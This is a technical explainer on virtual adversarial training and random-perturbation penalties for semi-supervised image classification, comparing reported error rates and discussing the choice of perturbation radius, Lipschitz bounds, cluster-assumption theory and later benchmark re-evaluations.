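Even after such an adjustment, the two penalties favour different networks. Suppose that at some input one network has a single non-zero eigenvalue of 9, and another has nine non-zero eigenvalues, each equal to 1. The mean eigenvalue is the same for both, so RPT penalises them equally. VAT penalises the first network nine times as much, because its predictions change very steeply in one direction.

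### Test errors with each penalty

Miyato and colleagues trained the same networks with each penalty. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network misclassified. They did not report results without a penalty for the runs with few labels.

| Training data | No penalty | RPT | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
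| MNIST, 100 labels | – | 6.81 | 1.36 |
| MNIST, 1,000 labels | – | 1.58 | 1.27 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | – | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56 | 14.87 |

VAT has the lower error in every row. With all labels, RPT gives more than half of VAT's improvement on MNIST and a little under half on CIFAR-10. The gap in error is largest on MNIST with 100 labels, where RPT also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.30 points against 0.03 for VAT. With 1,000 MNIST labels, the gap of 0.31 points is smaller than RPT's standard deviation of 0.54 over three runs, so it could be chance. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 gaps are several times the variation between runs.

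The 100-label result may be somewhat unfair to RPT. For MNIST with few labels, the paper's appendix gives a single search range for the radius, 0.05 to 10. If the same range was used for RPT, it may have excluded the large radii that random perturbations need.

The 2015 paper compared the methods on two artificial problems with 16 training points each. The points lay on two interlocking half-moons in one problem and on two circles in the other, and Miyato and colleagues embedded them in 100 dimensions. VAT found a sensible boundary for both problems, while RPT found one only for the moons.

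The advantage also appears without labels. In *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training*, Hu, Miyato and colleagues (2017) trained networks to sort inputs into clusters, using either VAT or RPT to keep the assignments smooth. They then matched the clusters to the true classes and measured the share of inputs assigned correctly. VAT reached 57.3% on SVHN and 98.4% on MNIST, compared with 35.9% and 89.6% for RPT. The two tied at about 45.5% on CIFAR-10, and RPT was 0.9 points ahead on Reuters, a collection of news articles, though that gap is well within the variation between runs. The paper nonetheless describes VAT as "consistently" better across its eight datasets.

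### Whether noise explains the difference

RPT could do worse than VAT because the mean eigenvalue of $H$ is the wrong thing to reduce, or because one random direction per input gives too noisy an estimate of a good penalty. The noise is certainly large. For example, if $H$ has a single non-zero eigenvalue, about half of all random directions give less than half the average penalty.

Miyato and colleagues tested the noise explanation on MNIST. They measured noise as the standard deviation of the penalty's gradient over random batches and perturbations, divided by the length of the average gradient. By this measure, RPT was up to three times as noisy as VAT. Averaging nine independent gradients cuts the standard deviation to a third, so they gave RPT nine random perturbations per update. They also tuned the weight of RPT's penalty, found that $\alpha=7$ worked best, and left VAT at $\alpha=1$.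 The weight scales the gradient and its noise equally, so it does not affect the noise comparison. Both methods used a radius of 2.0.

With nine perturbations, RPT's gradients were no noisier than VAT's at the start of training. RPT still performed worse and produced a network less robust to virtual adversarial perturbations. Gradient noise therefore cannot explain the whole difference, and Miyato and colleagues conclude that much of VAT's advantage comes from penalising the maximum.

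The experiment used a radius of 2.0, which was the best for VAT but not necessarily for RPT. RPT's 0.84% in the table comes from a search over much larger radii, but with a single perturbation per input. The paper does not report a run that combined low noise with a radius tuned for RPT.

### More rounds of power iteration

RPT amounts to VAT with $K=0$ rounds of power iteration, and the standard method uses $K=1$. To see whether more rounds help, Miyato and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. The test error was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations across runs, which were 0.16 to 0.38 points. The smoothness of the trained networks followed the same pattern, improving greatly from zero rounds to one and hardly at all after that.

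They inferred from this result that the largest eigenvalue was far above the second. Nearly equal top eigenvalues would explain the result just as well, because extra rounds would then barely raise the penalty.

### Why weight and radius stop being interchangeable

The weight $\alpha$ and the radius $\epsilon$ are interchangeable only at small radii, where the strength of the penalty depends on their product $\alpha\epsilon^2$. At larger radii, the weight still scales the penalty by the same factor at every input, but the radius changes which points the penalty compares, and therefore how much each input counts relative to the others.

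The logistic classifier shows the difference. Take one input with a prediction of 0.80 and another with 0.99, and perturb both towards the decision boundary:

| Radius | Weight | Penalty at 0.80 | Penalty at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.0015 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2.2 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.86 |

The last two rows have the same $\alpha\epsilon^2$. The penalty at the less confident input is about the same in both, but at the confident input it is nearly six times as large with the larger radius. The confident input lies about 0.92 from the boundary, so only the ball of radius 1 reaches the other side. No choice of $\alpha$ can make up for this, because the penalty at radius 0.1 depends only on the model's predictions within the smaller ball.

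On fully labelled MNIST, Miyato and colleagues tried different values of the weight $\alpha$ at radii of 1, 2 and 3 and found that $\alpha=1$ worked best, so they fixed it at 1 for the benchmarks. But the radii on CIFAR-10 were large, so by their own reasoning, tuning both the weight and the radius might have worked better there.

### Radii that are too small or too large

Miyato and colleagues also trained networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with a range of radii and examined the perturbed images each one produced. At small radii, people could hardly tell these images from the originals. The penalty was then so weak that training was close to ordinary training and accuracy improved little. At the best radius for CIFAR-10, the perturbed images were "on the verge of total corruption". At larger radii accuracy fell again, which Miyato and colleagues attribute to over-regularisation, since the penalty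 was smoothing predictions over images that look nothing like natural ones.

The radius was chosen for accuracy on unaltered images, and that criterion doesn't require the perturbation to be hard to see. This is why a method based on small changes can work best with such large ones.

A radius that works on one dataset cannot simply be reused on another. For example, Miyato and colleagues whitened the CIFAR-10 images with a linear transformation that removes correlations between pixels and evens out their variances, so a radius of 10 there is a distance between whitened images, not between the original pixel values. The number of labels may matter too. In their 2015 experiments on MNIST, they searched radii of 0.2 to 0.4 with 100 labels, but 1.5 to 2.5 with 600 or more.

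A radius that is too large does the most harm near a true class boundary, where the prediction should change quickly. Miyato and colleagues expect VAT to outperform RPT as long as the true class probabilities are about equally smooth in all directions around an input. That condition fails near a boundary, where VAT may flatten the prediction most in the direction in which the true class changes.

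In *Semi-supervised semantic segmentation needs strong, varied perturbations*, French, Laine and colleagues (2019) illustrate the danger with a two-dimensional example, using random perturbations and a penalty similar to RPT's. They spread unlabelled points evenly over the plane, with no gap between the two classes. The penalty flattened the predictions across the true boundary and did more harm than good. When they moved each point only along lines of constant distance from the boundary, the network learned the boundary well. This explains the failure but is not a practical fix, because it requires knowing where the boundary is.

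### Setting the radius separately for each input

If some inputs lie much closer to other classes than the rest do, any single radius will be too large for some inputs or too small for others. Hu and colleagues had a further reason to avoid a single radius: without labels, they could not tune one for each dataset. They set it from the data instead:

$$\epsilon(x) = c\,\sigma_{10}(x),$$

where $\sigma_{10}(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its tenth-nearest neighbour. Inputs in dense regions get a small radius and isolated ones a large radius. They used $c=0.25$ for VAT and $c=2.5$ for RPT on all eight datasets, so a random perturbation took each input well beyond its ten nearest neighbours. *Deep Clustering with a Constraint for Topological Invariance based on Symmetric InfoNCE* (2023) still uses a nearest-neighbour rule to set the radius for VAT.

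For semantic segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel, French and colleagues instead scaled the VAT radius for each image by the size of the image gradient, which measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. They report only one version of VAT in their main results, so the benefit of the scaling is unclear.

Most work on individual radii concerns adversarial training, where labels are available. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, point out that the usual ball around one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird also contains pictures of deer. A network that classifies the whole ball as "bird" therefore misclassifies the deer. Their method adjusts each image's radius during training. It attacks the image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches for a harmful perturbation in many small gradient steps. If the attack changes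 the predicted class, the radius shrinks a little, and otherwise it grows. All images share one radius for about the first ten epochs, because an untrained network is so easy to fool that individual radii would collapse.

With one CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy on clean images from 83.2% to 87.3% but lowered accuracy under a 1,000-step attack from 42.4% to 41.2%. The trade-off was less favourable on ImageNet, where clean accuracy rose from 51.0% to 62.7% but accuracy under the largest attacks fell from 35.8% to 22.7%.

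A related method, Margin Maximization Adversarial Training (MMA), sets each example's radius to the length of the shortest perturbation that changes its class. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes it as directly maximising the distance between the data and the decision boundary. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, report that MMA failed to improve on standard adversarial training against strong attacks. To avoid searching for a radius, they multiply the usual one by an exponential function of the margin, which is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the others. Confidently correct images therefore get larger perturbations and misclassified ones get smaller ones.

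Other rules are cruder. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) ranks images by how far their perturbations run along the surface on which the data lie. The top half get the full radius and the rest get zero, which saves computing a second set of perturbations. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026), a method for fine-tuning models on small datasets, divides the radius by ten whenever a perturbation doesn't raise the loss above its value on the clean input. This test would be useless for VAT, because the divergence is zero at the clean input and any change in the prediction raises it.

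The rules that depend on labels are also hard to apply to unlabelled data. If the predicted class replaced the correct one in Fakorede and colleagues' formula, the margin could never be negative. Every misclassified input would then get at least the standard radius, although Fakorede and colleagues recommend a smaller one for such inputs. Balaji and colleagues' test could use predicted classes, but the radius would then reflect the distance to the network's current boundary, even where that boundary is wrong.

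## How local smoothness makes a classifier respect clusters

Conditional entropy minimisation is meant to keep decision boundaries out of dense regions, but it measures confidence only at the training samples. Shu and colleagues point out that a network with enough capacity can be confident at every sample and still switch class between one sample and the next. The entropy measured at the samples is then a poor estimate of the entropy over the whole data distribution, and the boundary can run right beside the samples. They add the VAT penalty to prevent this. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* repeats the argument and also relies on it to select inputs for labelling by how much virtual adversarial perturbations change their predictions. It assumes a smooth network so that this score is meaningful.

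### A classifier that alternates between samples

Suppose each input is a single number and the samples in one cluster lie 0.1 apart. A two-class network gives the first sample a logit (the logarithm of the odds of class 1) of +5, the next −5, the next +5, and so on, and the logit changes linearly between samples. The network is 99.3% confident at every sample, where its entropy is only 0.04 nats. A network with a logit of +5 throughout the cluster has the same entropy at the samples, so the entropy term does not distinguish between them. If the cluster's inputs fill the interval evenly, the alternating network's average entropy over the interval is 0.32 nats, eight times its entropy at the samples.

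The VAT penalty differs clearly between the two networks. For the network that predicts different classes for neighbouring samples, the worst perturbation at radius 0.05 moves a sample to the midpoint between it and its neighbour, where the logit is 0 and both classes have equal probability. The divergence is 0.65. At radius 0.1, the perturbation reaches the neighbour, where the network gives the other class a probability of 99.3%, and the divergence is 4.9. The network with a constant logit has a penalty of zero at both radii.

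The second-order estimate at radius 0.05 is 0.08, about an eighth of the exact value. It is low because of the saturation described earlier, with $p(1-p)$ at 0.0066 at the sample but rising to 0.25 on the way to the midpoint. This does not affect VAT's penalty here, because VAT uses the estimate only to choose a direction. In one dimension there are only two directions, and from any sample inside the cluster both lead to a boundary.

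With more dimensions, the search could miss the direction that changes the prediction most. If the logit followed a rounded wave that peaked at each sample, its slope there would be zero, and so would the second-order estimate of the penalty. The exact penalties would still be 0.65 and 4.9, but the search would have no direction to follow under this approximation.

### What Grandvalet and Bengio warned about

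Shu and colleagues cite Grandvalet and Bengio for the claim that the entropy estimate fails when a classifier is not locally Lipschitz. Grandvalet and Bengio's own warning, about "wiggly functions", is less formal and applies only where data are not rare. The alternating network, whose entropy is 0.32 but was measured as 0.04, is an example. Grandvalet and Bengio recommend a smoothness constraint. They used weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, in their logistic regression experiments, and did not test deep networks.

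Besides discouraging a wiggly boundary, weight decay stops a classifier from lowering its entropy just by scaling up its weights. If a logistic classifier's boundary cuts through a cluster, multiplying the weights and intercept by 100 leaves the boundary where it was but makes the predictions for nearly all the samples almost certain. The entropy is then close to zero regardless of where the boundary lies. Weight decay keeps predictions near the boundary uncertain, so the entropy term favours a boundary in a sparse region. The VAT penalty has a similar effect, because a steep change of class raises the divergence for every sample within the perturbation radius of the boundary.

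### What each term of the loss contributes

A slightly larger example shows why training needs the labelled loss, the entropy term and the VAT penalty together. One cluster has 11 samples spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 1, and the other has 11 samples from 2 to 3. Only the outermost samples have labels, with class 1 at 0 and class 2 at 3. The table gives the average of each term for seven classifiers, with a VAT radius of 0.1. All logits lie between −5 and +5.

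| Classifier | Labelled loss | Entropy | VAT penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds everywhere | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Class 1 everywhere | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Alternating from sample to sample | 0.007 | 0.04 | 4.9 |
| Abrupt change in the middle of the left cluster | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Gradual change across the left cluster | 0.007 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Change in the gap | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Change in the gap, classes swapped | 5.0 | 0.04 | 0 |

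The first two classifiers are constant, so they give the same prediction at $x$ and $x+r$, and their VAT penalty is zero at any radius and for any data. The smoothness penalty alone therefore does not favor separating the clusters. The entropy term rules out a constant prediction of even odds, but not a confident constant prediction. Only the labels rule that out, and they also determine which class each cluster belongs to.

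The VAT penalty rules out the alternating classifier and is high for the abrupt change. With that change, two of the 22 samples lie within 0.1 of points with the opposite prediction, and each contributes 4.9. For boundaries this sharp, the penalty is roughly proportional to the share of samples close to the boundary, so it falls as the boundary moves into a sparser region.

The VAT penalty is close to zero for the gradual change, because the logit falls by only 1 from each sample to the next and no perturbation changes the prediction much. But the gradual change leaves several samples with uncertain predictions, so its entropy term is about four times as large as for a boundary in the gap. Only the classifier that changes in the gap and matches the labels has low values in all three columns. Shu and colleagues give the entropy and VAT terms equal weight on unlabelled data and use their sum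 to measure how much a classifier violates the cluster assumption. A later section reports their results from training without the VAT term.

### How the penalty differs from a Lipschitz bound

Shu and colleagues describe the VAT term as a way to impose the locally Lipschitz constraint. It is a looser condition, as a comparison with Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, makes clear. That method penalises a network at each input by

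$$\left(\max_{r\neq 0}\frac{d\big(f(x),f(x+r)\big)}{\|r\|} - K\right)_+,$$

where $d$ is a distance between outputs, $K$ is the largest Lipschitz constant the user will accept, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Terjék recovers VAT from this formula by setting $K=0$, limiting $r$ to the radius $\epsilon$, and assuming that the worst perturbation always has length $\epsilon$, so that the division by $\|r\|$ makes no difference. The derivation also needs a true distance, such as the Hellinger distance, in place of KL divergence, and it sets aside the fixed target.

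VAT doesn't divide by distance, so it measures how much a prediction changes but not how steeply. Suppose a logit ripples between 5 and 4.9 over a distance of 0.0001. Its slope is 1,000, ten times that of the alternating network, but the VAT penalty is only about 0.00003. A small penalty does limit the size of the change. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about KL divergence, if the largest divergence in the ball is $D$, no class probability changes by more than $\sqrt{D/2}$ anywhere in it. A penalty of 0.02 therefore limits the change to 0.1. This limit is the same for a tiny step as for a full radius, whereas a Lipschitz bound shrinks with the step.

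The VAT penalty is also an average over inputs, so a value of 0.02 could mean a penalty of 4.9 at 0.4% of the inputs and none elsewhere. Outside the balls the network can be arbitrarily steep, and a good classifier needs this freedom to change class in the gap. Hanneke, Kontorovich and Kornowski study averages of this kind in *Near-optimal learning with average Hölder smoothness*. Their measure generalises Lipschitz smoothness and depends on where the data lie, and they note that it can be far smaller than the worst-case constant.

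Even an explicit Lipschitz penalty does not guarantee a bound. Terjék applied one with $K=1$ to the critic of an image generator, a network that scores images as real or generated. In theory the critic must have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the measured slopes settled at about 5. In a semi-supervised test on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Terjék found that the penalty worked only with a fixed target and an added entropy term, as one would expect from VAT. The best version, which measured changes in the logits and drew the radius at random, reached 83.54% accuracy against 82.46% for VAT, a gain Terjék does not consider very significant.

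Probabilistic Lipschitzness has a similar name but describes the data and their true labels, not the trained network. For two classes with fixed labels, it limits the share of inputs that lie within a given distance of an input from the other class, and the limit may grow with the distance. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, calls it a notion of clusterability and dates it to 2011. Shu and colleagues credit Ben-David and Urner (2014), in *Domain adaptation*, with using it to formalise the cluster assumption for a nearest-neighbour method. If 1% of inputs lie within $\epsilon$ of an input from the other class, even a perfect classifier must change its prediction somewhere in the balls around them. A high VAT penalty at these inputs therefore doesn't indicate a mistake, and training can reduce it only by making the classifier less accurate or less confident.

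### From neighbouring samples to whole clusters

VAT compares each input only with nearby points, but overlaps between these neighborhoods can extend one class across an entire cluster. Suppose the predicted class is constant within a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around every sample. If two samples are less than $2\epsilon$ apart, their balls share a point, so both samples must have the same class as that point. The same argument applies to the second sample and a third one near it, and so on along the cluster. In the example, any radius above 0.05 links all 11 samples of a cluster, although its ends are 1.0 apart, so a single label determines the class of all 11.

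This reasoning requires that the predicted class never change within a ball, which a small VAT penalty does not guarantee. In the gradual case above, the prediction drifts from 99.3% for class 1 to 99.3% for class 2 in ten steps, none with a divergence above 0.12. The entropy term penalizes this drift, so the chain argument depends on both that term and VAT.

Kim and colleagues prove a version of this argument that shows how few labels are enough. They compare a trained classifier with the Bayes classifier, which always picks the class with the highest true probability. Their theorem concerns the region $\mathcal{X}(a)$, where the most probable class leads every other class by more than $a$. They write $\delta(a)$ for the probability that an input falls outside this region, and they interpret a small $\delta(a)$ as the cluster assumption. The smoothness measure, for inputs drawn from $\mathcal{X}(a)$,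 should read

$$u_{a,\epsilon}(f) = \Pr\big(C(x+r)\neq C(x)\ \text{for some } r \text{ with } \|r\|<\epsilon\big),$$

where $C$ is the predicted class. The paper prints "for all" in place of "for some". With that wording the measure is zero for every classifier, because the ball includes $r=0$, which never changes the class. The requirement would then exclude nothing, and the proof would fail.

Proposition 1 starts from a set of continuous functions that includes one whose predictions match the Bayes classifier. Among the functions in this set with the lowest $u_{a,\epsilon}$, choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes on $n$ labelled examples. If $\delta(a)$ and $\epsilon$ are small enough, there are positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, independent of $n$, such that with probability at least

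$$1 - c_2\,e^{-nc_1/2}$$

the chosen classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier on at least a share $1-\delta(a)$ of inputs. The proposition also assumes that every class occurs with positive probability and has a positive, continuous density over the input space.

The proof divides $\mathcal{X}(a)$ into finitely many separate pieces, which act as the clusters. A classifier with $u_{a,\epsilon}=0$ can't have a boundary inside a piece, so it gives each piece a single class. The labelled examples then decide that class by something close to a majority vote. The vote succeeds if, in every piece, the examples of the right class outnumber those of any other class by more than the number of labelled examples outside $\mathcal{X}(a)$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of random quantities, shows that the chance of failure falls exponentially with $n$. (The proof exchanges the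 two constants and leaves out a square in the exponent. Correcting this changes the constants but not the form of the result.)

The proof also requires $\delta(a)$, the total probability of the ambiguous inputs, to be less than $a$ times the probability of the smallest piece. For example, if $a=0.5$ and the smallest piece holds 10% of the data, less than 5% of inputs can be ambiguous. The radius $\epsilon$ must be smaller than the distance from $\mathcal{X}(a)$ to the Bayes classifier's boundary.

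For well-separated clusters, the main risk is that some cluster gets no label. If two equal clusters hold nearly all the data, labeling ten random points misses one of them with probability 0.2%. With twenty equal clusters, labeling a hundred random points still misses at least one about 11% of the time.

The proposition covers an idealised form of VAT. Its smoothness condition uses the true distribution, so the result does not depend on the number of unlabelled examples. The condition covers every perturbation in the ball, while VAT uses only the one that power iteration finds, and it counts changes of class instead of measuring divergence. It applies only inside $\mathcal{X}(a)$, which is unknown in practice, while VAT penalises ambiguous inputs as well. The proposition also assumes that training finds the best function in the set, which gradient descent may not do.

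Kim and colleagues then derive the VAT loss from their two measures. They replace the count of class changes with the cross-entropy between the predictions at $x$ and at the perturbed input. This cross-entropy equals the entropy of the prediction at $x$ plus the KL divergence, so the objective contains both of the terms that Shu and colleagues use. Kim and colleagues then fix the prediction at $x$, as VAT does, which makes the entropy a constant and leaves only the VAT penalty to affect training.

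### Expansion and self-training

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, develop a theory that also covers finite sets of unlabelled examples. They call two inputs neighbours if the balls of radius $r$ around them overlap, which is the same link as in the chain argument. They also allow ordinary image alterations such as crops, which enlarge the neighbourhoods. They replace the cluster assumption with two conditions.

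Separation requires that a perfect classifier change class within the ball for at most a small share $\mu$ of inputs. Expansion requires that each class hang together. For every set $V$ that contains at most half of class $i$,

$$P_i\big(\mathcal{N}(V)\big) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\},\qquad c>1,$$

where $P_i$ is the distribution of inputs in class $i$ and $\mathcal{N}(V)$ is the set of all neighbours of points in $V$. With $c=1.5$, for example, the neighbourhood of any 20% of a class must contain at least 30% of it.

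If a class satisfies expansion, a boundary that cuts through it must pass close to many of its inputs. Suppose a classifier puts 20% of a class on the wrong side. Call an input in this group stable if the prediction is the same throughout its ball. Any neighbour of a stable input that isn't in the stable set must be unstable. If it is on the same side, this is true by definition, and if it has a different prediction, its ball also contains a point with the stable input's prediction. Expansion guarantees that the stable inputs have many neighbours outside their set, so many inputs must be unstable. With $c=1.5$, at least 6.7% of the class is unstable, wherever the boundary runs. A class made of two distant halves doesn't satisfy expansion, because the neighbourhood of one half contains nothing from the other, and a boundary between them can leave every input stable.

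Wei and colleagues use this to prove an error bound for training without labels. The classifier minimises the share of unstable inputs, subject to the constraint that every class receives more than a certain share of the predictions. The constraint excludes constant classifiers, which would otherwise be optimal because they have no unstable inputs. If $c=1.5$ and the smallest true class holds more than $4\mu$ of the data, the error is at most $3\mu$ after the predicted classes are matched to the true ones. VAT has no such constraint on class sizes and relies on the labelled loss to exclude constant classifiers.

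They also analyse self-training, in which a classifier learns from the labels that an earlier classifier predicted, known as pseudo-labels. The new classifier minimises a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its share of unstable inputs. Its error satisfies

$$\mathrm{Err}(\text{new}) \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(\text{old}) + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu,$$

provided that $c>3$ and the old classifier misclassifies less than a third of every class. For example, if $c=6$, $\mu=0.5\%$ and the old classifier has an error of 15% in every class, the bound on the new error is 7.2%.

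The new classifier can improve on its teacher because examples with wrong pseudo-labels have neighbours with correct ones. If it copied a group of these errors, it could remain stable under small input changes only by making the same errors on the neighbours. Expansion ensures that this would create more disagreement with the pseudo-labels than copying the errors avoids. The theorem needs a larger $c$ than the result without labels because, in the worst case, pseudo-label errors could also cause the new classifier to make mistakes.

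Wei and colleagues present VAT as a practical form of their stability term. The match is close but not exact, because they count changes of class in their theorems, which concern the best possible classifier. Their theory also relates to the entropy term, because entropy minimisation is similar, and in some settings equivalent, to self-training with pseudo-labels that are updated at every step.

### Samples too far apart to link

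The chain argument works in the one-dimensional example because the samples are close together, which is not the case in image datasets. Wei and colleagues consider classes that each follow a round Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate, and set the radius to $1/(2\sqrt d)$. The full distribution satisfies expansion with $c=1.5$. But with $d=3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the radius is about 0.009, so two inputs are neighbours only if they are within 0.018 of each other. Two random samples from the same class are typically about 1.4 apart, nearly 80 times that distance.

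When the balls around the samples don't overlap, the loss no longer rules out a network that alternates between classes. If the samples are 0.1 apart, as before, but the VAT radius is reduced to 0.04, a network can hold its logit at +5 or −5 throughout each ball and flip in the remaining 0.02 between them. The entropy is still 0.04, the VAT penalty is zero, and the network can fit any labels. In high dimensions, a network of unlimited capacity could do the same with an entire training set, giving each sample an arbitrary class.

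Wei and colleagues answer that expansion needs to hold only for the full distribution, which includes images that could have been in the dataset but were not. If a network is stable on its training samples by a clear margin, and its weights are not too large, then it is probably stable on most unseen inputs too. Their bound on the share of unstable inputs includes a term that grows with the size of the weights and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. The unseen inputs then fill the gaps between training samples. In this theory, agreement across a cluster therefore comes partly from VAT and partly from the network's limited complexity. The theory gives no useful guarantee for a network whose weights are large enough to isolate each sample.

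Earlier theories of the cluster assumption, including Rigollet's, used methods that rely on the samples to fill the space. According to Wei and colleagues, the number of unlabelled examples these methods need grows exponentially with the dimension. Wei and colleagues' own bounds on this number grow only polynomially, provided some network can separate the true classes with a large margin.

No one can check expansion directly on real photographs, because it concerns the whole distribution, so Wei and colleagues used images from BigGAN, an image generator, instead. For images that a classifier got wrong, they searched everything the generator could produce and found correctly classified images nearby. The nearest images in a training set of 100,000 generated images were much further away. This supports the idea that the links exist among unseen images, at least for a generator's output, which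 may be smoother than real photographs.

### Clusters too close together

The opposite problem arises when the gap between clusters of two different classes is narrower than $2\epsilon$. The balls around points at the edges of the gap then overlap, and the chain argument joins the clusters into one. Suppose the gap in the earlier example shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1. The true boundary now has a VAT penalty of 0.45, the same as an abrupt boundary through the middle of the left cluster. Neither VAT nor the entropy term favours the true boundary any longer, and only additional labels near the gap could identify it.

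Separation can still hold when the classes look thoroughly mixed. In Wei and colleagues' Gaussian example, the class centres need to be only about $\sqrt{(\log d)/d}$ apart, up to a constant factor. For $d=3{,}072$ this is roughly 0.05, far less than the typical distance of 1.4 between samples of one class, so grouping samples by distance would fail. But the example uses a very small radius, whereas perturbations at the radius Miyato and colleagues found best for CIFAR-10 almost destroyed the images. Neither theory gives a reason to expect separation at that radius.

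### Classes that share a cluster

If the true boundary runs through a dense region, both unlabelled terms push the classifier away from it, and a larger unlabelled set only makes the wrong boundary look better supported. Grandvalet and Bengio measured the effect for entropy minimisation in their 50-dimensional test, where the boundary cuts each cloud in half. A mixture model, which fits one Gaussian per class, got steadily worse as they added unlabelled data. Logistic regression with the entropy term did about as well as with labelled data alone, but only because cross-validation had reduced the weight of the entropy term almost to zero.

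They also tested a method that passes labels between nearby points. Its error was about 50%, no better than guessing, compared with 7% to 9% for entropy minimisation. The comparison is unfavourable to local methods, since the same method had errors of 21% to 30% even when the clusters matched the classes.

Their experiment on faces has the same problem in real data. It used 375 photographs of seven expressions, with several photographs of each person, and a tenth of the photographs were labelled. Nearest-neighbour classification had an error of 63.1%, probably because it matched people instead of expressions. A classifier that ignored the unlabelled photographs had an error of 53.6%. The entropy term lowered this to 52.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

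VAT also measures closeness by straight-line distance, so it can favour similar predictions for photographs of the same person. A user could reduce $\alpha$ or $\epsilon$ until the penalty stopped doing harm, as cross-validation did for the entropy term. Detecting the harm requires enough labelled examples, and Grandvalet and Bengio had at least 50 in their artificial tests. With only one or two labels per class, a user could not reliably tell whether the penalty was helping or harming.

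## Results when few examples are labelled

Researchers usually test VAT on a fully labelled dataset after hiding most of the labels. In the two standard tests, the network gets labels for 1,000 SVHN digits or 4,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other training images are used without labels. The test images keep their labels, so researchers can measure whether the penalty improves accuracy.

### The 2017 results

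Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with other methods of the time, using the error rates reported in those methods' own papers. The table gives the percentage of test images misclassified. "Augmented" means training also used randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the images.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | SVHN, augmented | CIFAR-10, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN with feature matching | 8.11 | 18.63 | – | – |
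| Π-model | 5.43 | 16.55 | 4.82 | 12.36 |
| Temporal ensembling | – | – | 4.42 | 12.16 |
| VAT | 5.77 | 14.18 | 5.42 | 11.36 |
| VAT with entropy term | 4.28 | 13.15 | 3.86 | 10.55 |

The first method trains the classifier alongside a generator of artificial images. The Π-model runs each image through the network twice, with different random noise, and penalises the difference between the two predictions. Temporal ensembling compares the current prediction with a running average of earlier ones.

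VAT alone had the lowest error on CIFAR-10, but the Π-model did better on SVHN, both with and without augmentation. Adding the entropy term gave VAT the lowest error on both datasets, with and without augmentation. The term cut the error by more than a quarter on SVHN and by about 7% on CIFAR-10. Augmentation lowered VAT's CIFAR-10 error by 2.8 points, and Miyato and colleagues concluded that the effects of VAT and augmentation overlap little, so the two work well together.

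The comparison has two weaknesses. The figures for the rival methods came from other groups' code and training procedures, so some of the differences may not be due to the methods. Miyato and colleagues also did not report their network's results on these tasks with the labelled images alone, so the table does not show how much the unlabelled images helped VAT.

### A comparison with equal tuning

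Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, addressed both problems. They reimplemented the main methods in one codebase and used each to train the same network, a Wide ResNet with 1.5 million parameters. They gave each method, and a baseline that used only the labelled images, 1,000 trials of automated tuning. They then simplified the settings by hand, keeping as many as possible the same across methods.

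| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 20.26 | 12.83 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78 | 7.62 |
| Π-model | 16.37 | 7.19 |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87 | 5.65 |
| VAT | 13.86 | 5.63 |
| VAT with entropy term | 13.13 | 5.35 |

VAT cut the baseline's error by about a third on CIFAR-10 and by more than half on SVHN. It clearly outperformed Mean Teacher on CIFAR-10 and matched it on SVHN. Mean Teacher takes its target predictions from a copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the network's own.

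The entropy term helped less than in 2017, lowering the error by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on SVHN. The SVHN gain is not much larger than the variation between runs. Oliver and colleagues gave the term a weight of 0.06 and the VAT penalty a maximum weight of 0.3, while Miyato and colleagues had given both a weight of 1. In a small test on two interlocking half-moons, VAT found the right boundary, but the entropy term alone produced one that wound around individual points and cut through both moons, as Grandvalet and Bengio had warned.

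The gains from all these methods are smaller when measured against a well-tuned baseline. For example, in the Π-model's original paper, unlabelled data lowered the CIFAR-10 error from 34.85% to 12.36%, but in Oliver and colleagues' experiment the error fell only from 20.26% to 16.37%. They also trained a much larger, strongly regularised network on the 4,000 labelled images alone. Its error was 13.4%, nearly as low as the smaller network's error with VAT and the entropy term.

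Pretraining on another labelled dataset gave an even lower error. The same Wide ResNet, trained first on a shrunken version of ImageNet and then on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, had an error of 12.09%. When Oliver and colleagues removed the 252 ImageNet classes that resembled CIFAR-10 classes, the error was 12.91%, still slightly lower than with VAT and the entropy term. Pretraining on ImageNet gave no convincing results on SVHN, so this alternative needs a related labelled dataset.

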